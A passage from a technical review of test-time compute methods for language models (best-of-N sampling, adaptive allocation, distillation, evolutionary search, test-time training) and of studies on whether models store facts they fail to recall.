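Snell and colleagues also compared extra test-time compute with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, and generation takes two per generated token. A model with M times as many parameters therefore multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its computation per answer by

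M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / generated tokens)

The generated tokens are those that the model would produce over its whole period of use, before any extra sampling. For M = 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows:

| Generated tokens per training token | Extra compute available per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

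Training a smaller model saves compute only once, so if the model is heavily used, the saving allows few extra samples per answer. The smaller model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions and under light use, while the larger one did better on the hardest questions and under heavy use. Extra samples don't change the base distribution, but a larger model has a different one, so it can make answers likely that the smaller model almost never produces.

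### Giving more samples to the prompts that need them

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) keeps ordinary best-of-N but varies N between prompts. In the paper's simplest example, a program has 50 samples to spend on two problems, one with p = 0.95 and the other with p = 0.05. Drawing 25 for each solves 1.72 problems on average. Drawing 10 for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever problem is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

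For graded scores, their method has three steps:

1. Draw the same number of answers for every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate the distribution of scores for each prompt by smoothing the observed scores.
3. Assign each remaining sample to the prompt where it would raise the expected best score most, then draw all of these samples at once.

In the main tests, five prompts shared 600 samples. The first step used 90 per prompt, leaving 150 to distribute. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the batch's total score was higher than with equal allocation in a median of 54–62% of runs, where 50% would mean no improvement.

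Raman and colleagues also report that the method competes with equal allocations that have 20% more samples. The actual saving is probably smaller, because their measure somewhat inflates the figure. It adds up the probabilities of at least tying with best-of-N for every N up to 240, and by that measure plain best-of-120 on a single prompt would seem to compete with about 130 samples.

#### Taking waiting time into account

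With only one prompt, AdaBoN has no other prompts to allocate samples to, so it always uses the full budget over two rounds. Jacobson and colleagues instead use the first batch to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it.

Their method converts the best score so far into a rank u, the share of the model's answers that would score lower. A second batch of N answers then raises the rank by an expected

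N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

A second batch of 40 has an expected gain of 0.076 if u is 0.90 but only 0.006 if u is 0.98. The program draws the batch only if this gain outweighs the samples and the predicted wait. A slow first batch usually means the second will be slow too, so the program stops sooner when the server is busy.

Jacobson and colleagues tested this by simulation, with 960 stored scores per prompt and randomly generated waiting times. When waiting time did not count toward the cost, the method matched the results of best-of-40 at 10.1% lower cost. The method has to estimate u from the first batch, and knowing u exactly would have raised the saving to 25%.

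When waiting was penalized, the savings ranged from about zero to 28%. They were largest when the penalty was high and the wait grew in proportion to batch size. They almost vanished when every batch took the same time regardless of size, because a single large batch was then usually better. A test on a real server could give different results.

AdaBoN and its latency-aware successor change only the compute and time spent on sampling. Every sample still comes from the same distribution, so an answer with a tiny p remains just as rare.

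### Stopping early

A program can also stop sampling as soon as it has an acceptable answer, but reward models trained on comparisons learn only which answer is better, so they can't tell whether either is acceptable. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let the people comparing answers reject all of them. The resulting reward model scores acceptable answers above zero. The program draws small batches in sequence and stops when an answer passes the threshold.

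In a test based on the sentiment of film reviews, this made answering more than 22% faster on average. When Rho and Lee tuned the method for reliability instead, it returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than best-of-N. The two results come from different settings, so a user can't expect both at once.

Other methods abandon poor candidates before they are complete. Jacobson and colleagues describe two: Speculative Rejection, which predicts final scores from partial answers and drops the lowest, and ST-BoN, which keeps the candidate whose early internal activations agree most with the others'. If a program drops three quarters of its candidates after a quarter of their length, it generates about 44% as many tokens as it would by completing them all.

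Early stopping reduces compute but can't produce new answers. It can also lose a correct answer by dropping a candidate that starts badly but would have reached it.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Distillation moves the extra computation from inference to training. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model so that one of its samples resembles the sample that best-of-N would select from the original model. The trained model then generates one answer per prompt instead of N.

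Imitating a large N directly would require many samples per training prompt, so BOND imitates best-of-2 repeatedly. Choosing the better of two best-of-2 winners is the same as choosing the best of four original samples. After ten perfect rounds, the model would match best-of-1,024. In a summarization experiment, models trained to imitate a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving early, while repeated imitation kept raising the reward. Sessa and colleagues note that a large effective N still risks reward over-optimization.

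Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train a model on both the best and the worst of n answers. They prove that, when ties are negligible, best-of-n beats a single sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 89% for n = 8. They show that almost no other method could win more often with the same KL divergence, so best-of-n is a sensible target to imitate. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) proposes a third way to train toward the same target.

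Whether distillation saves money depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer draws eight answers for each of 100,000 training prompts and trains once on the best and worst. By the approximation above, training on an answer takes about as much compute as generating three, so each prompt takes as much as generating 14. The distilled model generates seven fewer answers per question, so the savings equal the compute spent on distillation after about 200,000 questions, not counting scoring.

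Distillation changes the base distribution. A perfect imitation of best-of-N would make some answers up to N times as probable, but an answer with p = 0 would stay at zero. The distilled model also answers without the scorer, so it can only use patterns that carry over from its training prompts. It might learn to avoid a common algebra mistake, but training on correct guesses of random codes wouldn't help it guess a new one.

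## Equal-budget comparisons with other search methods

Unlike best-of-N, evolutionary search and test-time training use the scores of earlier attempts to change what the model tries next. With the same budget, they do far better than best-of-N on some tasks and little or no better on others.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives every method the same model, prompt, scorer and budget. The prompt is easy to overlook. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the center. All three runs with these hints reached the system's best published result, compared with only one of three runs with a plain prompt. The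 same expert prompt lowered the best result of independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626, so hints written for one method may not help another.

The budget can be a number of samples, an amount of money or a length of time, and the choice can favor one method. With the same $20 budget, Gideoni and colleagues found that independent sampling took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours because each of its steps has to wait for earlier results. Test-time training also needs extra computation to update the model's weights. Barnes (2026) reports in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* that 320 independent attempts took 42 minutes, while the same number with a training step took about 60 minutes.

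### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search usually looks for a computer program that scores well on some measure:

1. Have the model write some programs, run and score them, and store them in an archive.
2. Choose a few stored programs, favoring high scores but leaving weaker or unusual ones some chance.
3. Put these programs in the prompt and ask the model for a better one.
4. Run and score the new program, add it to the archive, and go back to step 2.

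Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of the model's answers, even though its weights stay fixed. Suppose a fast program needs three improvements, and the model finds each one in 1% of attempts once it has the one before. A single attempt from scratch finds all three with probability 0.01³, so best-of-N needs a million samples on average. A search method that stores each improvement and builds on it needs about 300.

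As with testing a code one digit at a time, this saving requires a scorer that gives credit for partial progress.

### How test-time training works

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keep an archive too, but they also train the model on its own attempts. They applied their method, TTT-Discover, to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It repeats these steps 50 times:

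1. Choose eight stored solutions as starting points, favoring those that have led to good results and those that the search has rarely tried.
2. Have the model make 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in total.
3. Run and score the attempts, and add the new solutions to the archive.
4. Adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

At the end, the program returns the best solution from any step.

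Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the training weight

e^(βR) / (the average of e^(βR)) − 1

The average is over attempts from the same starting point. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the average score would give weights of −1, 0 and 1. With β = 2, TTT-Discover's formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so training also makes the middle attempt less probable. The method adjusts β automatically to keep each update from changing the model too much, and adds a penalty for moving far from the original model.

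### TTT-Discover against best-of-25,600

Yuksekgonul and colleagues spent about $500 per problem on 25,600 attempts, made in 50 steps of 512. They compared the results with the best of 25,600 independent samples from the original model.

| Task | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380927 |
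| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50973 |
| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 554,171 | 567,062 | 566,997 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TriMul is a matrix operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The task is to write a fast kernel for it, a program that runs on a graphics processor such as Nvidia's H100. The best-of-N kernel took more than four times as long as TTT-Discover's and was slower than the fifth-best human entry.

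The minimum overlap problem is to spread the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers as evenly as possible. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on a constant, and smaller bounds are better. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, had lowered the bound from the human record of 0.380927 to 0.380924. Best-of-N reached 0.380906, an improvement over the human record about 40% as large as TTT-Discover's.

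TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve's record on a second autocorrelation inequality, and its kernels for another operation, MLA-Decode, were no faster than the best human-written kernel.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the same number of attempts to OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. It did worse than best-of-N on the minimum overlap problem but better on both autocorrelation inequalities and on the cell data. Its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit before finishing, so evolutionary search can probably do better than these results.

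### Whether discovery needs ideas beyond the training data

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery problems, by definition, require ideas beyond both the model's training data and all existing human knowledge. They say a model with fixed weights can't learn such ideas from its attempts, so the model should keep learning while it works on the problem.

The minimum overlap result is evidence against the first part of this argument. The original model beat the published record without any weight updates and without seeing its earlier attempts. A new result doesn't require a new idea, because the model writes a program that searches for a good construction for up to ten minutes. Even TTT-Discover's winning program combined standard techniques, including gradient descent and simulated annealing. The 600 numbers that make up the record construction came from running this program, so the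 model didn't need to know them.

On TriMul, 25,600 independent attempts fell far short of the human record, but this doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The competition's organizers reviewed TTT-Discover's kernels and described the strategy as similar to that of the best human entries, only better executed. The kernels merge small operations to reduce memory traffic, use lower numerical precision, and leave the largest multiplication to an existing library. The difficulty was probably getting many known techniques to work together in a single attempt, and best-of-N's failure shows that it is inefficient at this.

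### How much comes from the weight updates

Unlike best-of-N, TTT-Discover updates the model's weights and reuses earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested each change separately on TriMul. They used their own timing setup for these runs, so the times differ slightly from the official ones above.

| Reuses solutions | Updates weights | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No (best-of-N) | 5,352 |
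| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Reuse alone accounts for 79% of the total reduction in running time, and adding weight updates accounts for the other 21%. Reuse made the best kernel 2.6 times faster, and the updates made it another 1.7 times faster, which took it past the best human entry. Without reuse, 50 rounds of weight updates reduced the running time by only 1.5%.

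The training objective also mattered. When the researchers still let the model build on earlier solutions but trained it to raise its average score, the best time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with no training. These figures are for one task, TriMul, and the researchers say more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Still, most of the advantage over best-of-N on this task seems to come from building on earlier solutions, which doesn't require changing the model.

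### Where simple sampling does about as well

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had $20 per problem, the same plain prompt and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Independent sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. ShinkaEvolve therefore did somewhat better overall, though the result is often quoted, accurately, as independent sampling matching or beating it on four of nine problems. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a repeat might change some of these results.

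They also tried a simple sequential method that generates 20 programs at a time and shows the model three random working programs from the previous batch, along with their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, even though it doesn't favor high-scoring programs.

The pattern was similar in machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized evolutionary system, on two of ten tasks, while the sequential method did so on six. But on ten optimization problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. These experiments suggest that showing the model earlier attempts often helps, although elaborate rules for choosing which attempts to show add little.

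#### Changing the problem instead of the search

For one of the nine problems, an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All of them searched the same narrow family of functions, built from the first four terms of a series. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the series to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

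Narrowing the search had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at the same total of 2.514. No search method can find the best solutions if the formulation excludes them, even with more samples.

### Mixed measures in the KernelBench comparison

Barnes compared best-of-N with test-time training on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast kernels, and reported success rates of 90% for best-of-64 and 30.6% for test-time training. These two figures measure different things on different tasks.

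The 90% means that on 18 of 20 tasks, at least one of 64 samples was correct and faster than the reference code. On one of the other two tasks, the reference was already close to optimal, and on the other, no sample was correct. The 30.6% covers only five of the tasks and is the share of individual samples that were correct and fast after one to five training steps. The comparable figure for independent samples on those five tasks is 39.8%, so the real gap is about nine percentage points.

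Barnes reports per-task results for one of the three runs. At every training step in that run, at least one of the 32 attempts on each of the five tasks was correct and fast. By the measure used for best-of-64's 90% score, the trained model therefore scored 100% on these five tasks, as did best-of-64.

Barnes also concludes that training did worse than drawing a single sample, because its 30.6% success rate is below the 53.3% on his scaling curve for one sample. But the 53.3% differs from the 39.8%, which is also supposed to be the success rate of one independent sample on the same tasks. The two figures come from different numbers of runs, which may explain part of the difference.

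On a second set of five tasks, independent sampling had a success rate of 36.9%, while the test-time training run had 17.5% before its first update and 16.3% after it. Both started from the same model, so something other than training must have caused nearly all of this gap. On the first set, a learning rate ten times smaller raised the peak in one run from 42.5% to 55.0%.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a few training steps do harm, and better evidence that the tasks were easy for sampling. On the first five tasks, 16 samples included a fast, correct kernel 99.9% of the time, so a more elaborate method had almost no room to improve on sampling.

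### Searching for research ideas

Evolutionary search had a clearer advantage in an experiment where a language model proposed research ideas. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which the model suggests, in plain English, ways to improve the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. The system turns each idea into code, trains nanoGPT for 25 minutes, and measures how well it predicts unseen text.

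*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compares best-of-N with a search that proposes 80 ideas per round. After the first round, the search initially splits its ideas evenly between combinations of earlier ideas that beat the baseline and ideas unlike those already tried. With GPT-5 proposing the ideas, the search and best-of-80 performed about equally in the first round. From the second round on, the search did much better than best-of-N with the same total number of ideas, up to 240. The paper takes this as evidence that GPT-5 was using earlier results.

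The comparison covers only three rounds on one task. GPT-5's gains from the search also leveled off early, so best-of-N might narrow the gap with a larger budget. Yang also tried reinforcement learning on the experimental results. It raised the ideas' average score but not their best score. Similarly, training on the average score helped TTT-Discover little.

### How the number of runs changes the ranking

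Evolutionary search depends on luck, because a good early program can affect the rest of the run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method on each task. They then calculated how each method would have done with fewer runs or fewer steps.

On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last when each method had one run, but first when each had 40. The best way to divide a budget also depended on the method. With a tenth of the full budget on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. Best-of-N is the extreme case in which every run lasts one step. A comparison that gives an evolutionary method one long run may therefore make it look better or worse than if the same budget were split into shorter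 runs.

Extra runs also exposed a faulty checker. On another task, a program had to schedule 100 transactions, but the checker didn't confirm that all of them were included. Two of 40 runs by a method called AdaEvolve produced programs that scheduled only one transaction. The best of these scored more than four times as high as any program that scheduled all 100. At that rate of two in 40, a single run would have a 95% chance of missing the flaw.

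Noisy scores can also create false differences between methods. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design procedures for solving competition mathematics problems with a small model. After they evaluated the winning procedures ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

### What could reconcile the results

Barnes suggests that test-time training helps on discovery problems because their scores carry little information, so a model needs many updates to learn from them. He argues that kernel speeds are more informative, so a model learns all it can from them in one or two updates. This explanation doesn't fit the experiments. TriMul is also a kernel task with running time as the score, TTT-Discover works only with continuous scores, and both studies used gpt-oss-120b. Barnes also says, incorrectly, that Yuksekgonul and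 colleagues made no equal-budget comparison with best-of-N.

The number of updates is a more plausible explanation, but only a partial one. TTT-Discover made 50 updates, each from 512 attempts, while Barnes made only a few, each from 160. However, 50 updates without reuse achieved almost nothing on TriMul. Barnes's version also had no archive and used a standard objective, and either could account for much of the difference.

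The two studies also started from different models. Before the comparison, Barnes had trained the model by reinforcement learning on 80 other KernelBench tasks, and 98.4% of its kernels were already correct. It may have learned most of what a few more updates could teach it. Testing this would require running the same method from both starting models.

Perhaps the most important difference is p, the probability that a sample from the original model is good enough. The model produced a good enough solution within 16 samples on Barnes's first five tasks, but none of 25,600 samples on TriMul matched the best human kernel, which implies that p is below about 0.012% there. Best-of-N should do well when p is far above 1/N, and a few hundred trial samples can often show whether it is.

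Barnes also argues that the best kernels are among the model's least probable answers. In ten trials on the first five tasks, the least probable correct kernel was faster than the reference 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the most probable one. But across 19 tasks, the least probable kernel won on only nine, so choosing it seems a poor general rule.

#### When feedback carries over between attempts

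In *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) give a theoretical reason why learning from attempts can help. They consider a program that aims to draw an n-token answer from a distribution that favors good answers. It builds the answer using a guide that estimates, to within a constant factor, how promising each partial answer is. They prove that if the target distribution could be anything, every method needs roughly n² queries to the guide, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fewer queries are enough if the target belongs to a known and sufficiently small family of distributions.

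In a small family, feedback on one partial answer also gives information about others. Kernels plausibly have this structure, since a trick that speeds up one version often speeds up another, whereas a wrong guess at a random four-digit code rules out only that guess. The theorem counts queries and doesn't model weight updates, so it can't predict how much TTT-Discover should gain on a given task.

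### Feeding good attempts back into the prompt

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) studies a method between best-of-N and evolutionary search. The method draws one answer at a time and adds it to the prompt if it scores above a threshold. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring answer.

Their theory treats the training text as the work of several kinds of writers, with each sequence of answers coming from a single kind. An ideal model that sees earlier answers in its prompt works out which kind of writer probably produced them, and continues in the same way:

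P(y | x, earlier answers) = the sum over writers of P(writer | earlier answers) × P(y | x, writer)

Suppose that 1% of the text comes from careful writers, who give the best answer to a problem 10% of the time, and that other writers never give it. From the bare prompt, the chance p of sampling the best answer is 0.001, so best-of-N needs 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of success. Suppose also that some other answers pass the threshold, and that careful writers are ten times as likely to give each of them. If one sample in 20 passes the threshold, collecting three of these answers takes about 60 samples. With all three in the prompt, the model's probability that it is imitating a careful writer rises from 1% to 91%. The chance of sampling the best answer is then 9.1%, so 32 more samples give a 95% chance of success.

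The theorem makes this general. Let M be roughly the number of samples that best-of-N needs, M* the number it would need if it could sample from the best kind of writer alone, and n̄ the expected number needed to collect enough good answers to identify that writer. If M is larger than n̄, then apart from logarithmic factors the method needs at most about

M* + √(n̄ × (M − M*))

With M = 1,000,000 and both M* and n̄ equal to 100, this comes to about 10,100 samples. When M is below n̄, the guarantee is no better than best-of-N's, so the method should help mainly on hard problems.

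The proof assumes that the scores are accurate and that high-scoring answers clearly indicate the best kind of writer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce mistakes if bad answers also score well.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, using two small Qwen models and keeping up to three accepted answers in the prompt. It generally beat best-of-N at the same number of samples, although best-of-N gradually caught up on three of the five benchmarks. Comparing at equal sample counts slightly favors the new method, because its longer prompts take more compute to process. With a reward model that judged only whole solutions, accuracy dipped slightly at the largest budgets, and the researchers suspect reward over-optimization was the cause.

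Yu and colleagues also prove that no set of earlier answers can make the best answer more probable than it is for the kind of writer most likely to give it, because the model's prediction is always an average over writers. In the example, p can never exceed 10%, and if no writer ever gave the answer, p would stay at zero. In this theory, earlier answers only change how much weight each kind of writer gets in the average. The theory leaves out editing an earlier solution and building on its contents, which is how reuse works on TriMul, so the limit doesn't apply to evolutionary search in general.

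## Tests of factual recall: answers a model almost never produces

When a model fails a hard mathematics problem, it may have lacked a fact or made a mistake in its reasoning. Closed-book question answering separates these causes better. The model answers short factual questions without documents, search or other tools, and a grader compares each answer with a known one. A model can seldom work out a birthplace or the author of an obscure novel from other facts, so faulty reasoning rarely causes a wrong answer. If the right answer never appears, the model either didn't store it or can't recall it.

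### Ranking answers that the model never gives

*Inside-Out*, the study behind the Volvo B58 example, tries to distinguish these two explanations. Gekhman and colleagues took about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikidata. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The researchers left out questions about birthplaces because a city and a country could both be correct.

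The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples per question at a temperature of 1, and another language model graded the answers. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. When the reference answer was missing from the samples, they added it to the candidates.

They then compared several ways of scoring the candidates by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and measuring how often the correct answer scored higher. The Volvo question had two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Scoring by the model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and scoring by the probability it gave to "correct", ranked five correctly. The probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal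 activations, ranked all eight correctly.

The probe's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. They chose questions the model could answer so that the probe would learn to compare answers to the same question. Otherwise, it might have learned only to detect whether the model knew the subject.

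For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's output probabilities. It beat the best of those scores by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma, or 40% on average. These are relative differences, so a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs would count as 40%.

On 9% of the questions, about a sixth of those without a correct sample, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. On the others without a correct sample, the probe's ranking provided no such evidence that the model had stored the answer.

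The researchers also used each score to choose a final answer. These are the average results for the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote among 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest probability under the model | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer always included | 32.0% |
| Perfect scorer, samples only | 44.3% |

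Drawing 1,000 samples and choosing among them with the probe gained only 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding. Always including the reference answer among the samples would have gained another 8.3 points, but no real system can do this because it requires knowing the answer.

Even more correct answers were lost in selection. The samples contained a correct answer on 44.3% of the questions, but the probe chose one on 23.7%. Some of those correct samples were probably lucky guesses, which the probe would have had no basis for choosing. The ranking gap is also a poor predictor of how much sampling misses. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 3.9 points from the added answers, compared with 11.9 for Mistral.

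### Whether the probe measures the model's knowledge

The probe is a trained classifier, so it might have learned the facts from its training data instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using different people, products and works in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, and on the model's input embeddings, which represent tokens before the model has processed them. On a balanced test, these classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 64% of the time. The probe's advantage must therefore come from the model's processing.

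But 64% is modest, and the probe can rank an answer first while still giving it a low score. Its top answer, "Volvo Buses", scored 0.465, which means slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

Recognizing an answer also takes less information than producing it. Picking one of 100 candidates takes fewer than 7 bits, while naming one of a million people takes about 20. A model that has stored only an author's nationality and period might be able to rule out the wrong candidates. An added reference answer is also the only candidate the model didn't generate, and the probe might rank it first for that reason. A stronger test would also add wrong answers that the model never generates, to see how often the probe ranks those first.

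The experiment is good evidence that these models contain information about answers that doesn't appear in their samples, but weaker evidence that they have stored each of those facts in full.

### Correct answers without recall

Sampling can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Suppose that a model knows the names of the positions in various sports but nothing about which player plays where. In EntityQuestions, the training questions about players' positions have only 52 distinct answers, while those about people's children have 9,608. If the model picks evenly from the right list, and the list contains the correct answer, its coverage is:

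| Samples | 52 possible answers | 9,608 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 85.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 9.9% |

With 100 samples, the model gives at least one correct answer to 85.7% of the questions about positions without recalling anything about any player. Without outside information about the right answer, the accuracy of its selected answers stays at 1.9%.

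Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested how much of the success of repeated sampling on real benchmarks could come from guessing common answers. Their baseline ignored the question and listed the most common answers in the benchmark's training set. For EntityQuestions, it used a separate list for each kind of question. They compared k answers from the list with k samples from a model, for k up to 1,000.

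On EntityQuestions, the list overtook all four Gemini and Gemma models once k was large enough. The list did better on questions about players' positions, but sampling did better on questions about spouses and children, which have thousands of possible answers. *Inside-Out* used only questions that are hard to guess, so guessing should have inflated its coverage less.

The list also beat all eight Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. This makes Pythia-160M's 57% coverage in *Large Language Monkeys* much less impressive. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

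The comparison somewhat favors the list, because it never repeats an answer, while independent samples often do. Stronger models also did much better than the list on MATH:

| Method on MATH, 1,000 attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| List of common answers | 73% |
| 10 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then 990 from the list | 91% |
| 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97% |

Yona and colleagues suggest that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The results fit this only roughly. Replacing 990 samples with guesses raised the share of unsolved problems from 3% to 9%, so the later samples still included correct answers that were missing from the list of guesses.

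### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

The method in *Inside-Out* requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's answers. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

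They test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it:

- To test storage, they give the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if the model is right more than half the time on either task.
- To test recall, they ask four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model must be right more than half the time on all four.

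Each model answered every question eight times. In the storage test, the models always answered without reasoning first, because reasoning might have let them infer a fact they hadn't stored. They took the recall test both with and without reasoning.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest of the 13 models tested, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and still failed on 11–12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures didn't fall in the same way.

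Recall was hardest for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these facts, close to the 99.5% it had stored from popular pages. But without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones.

#### How the scoring rules affect the gap

The rules make some gap between storage and recall almost inevitable, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as recalled. Real results on the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

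Results by question direction suggest that the gap is partly real. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74.0% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order for most models, so these models seem able to recognize some answers they can't produce.

A model can fail the recall test on a question and still produce the right answer fairly often. If it answers correctly in three of eight attempts, it fails the test, but ten samples would include the right answer about 99% of the time. Best-of-N might therefore correct many of these failures, if a scorer could identify the correct answer.

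The storage figures probably don't apply to facts in general, either. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, and developers probably prioritize it in training data. The text before a fact may also help a model guess it, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude easily guessed facts.

### How reasoning helps a model recall facts

Reasoning before answering can help even when a question only requires recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning also made repeated answers more consistently correct, so the gain didn't come simply from trying more varied answers.

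Reasoning changes the probability of an answer because the model generates the answer after the reasoning text, r:

P(answer | question) = the sum over r of P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

An answer that is very unlikely directly after the question may be much more likely if the model first writes certain intermediate texts r. If the model often generates such texts, the probability p that a single sample gives the answer rises without any change to the model's weights.

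In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared coverage with reasoning switched on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set, and drew up to 100 samples per question. Coverage was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened as the number of samples grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled coverage at some sample counts.

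Reasoning didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that it mainly helped with recall. The Qwen comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because the researchers used the developer's recommended top-p of 0.95 with reasoning and 0.8 without it. The lower top-p excludes more low-probability tokens, which could have reduced coverage without reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes and still improved with reasoning.

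All of these comparisons also use equal numbers of samples, not equal compute. A sample with reasoning can be many times as long as a short answer, so the same compute would produce many more samples without reasoning.

#### Extra computation and related facts

Further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash tested why reasoning helps. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to match its length. Single-sample accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation even when the text is meaningless. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

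The content of the reasoning matters too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model still answered correctly. On both question sets, a short list of such facts recovered most of the coverage gained from reasoning, and did considerably better than meaningless text of similar length.

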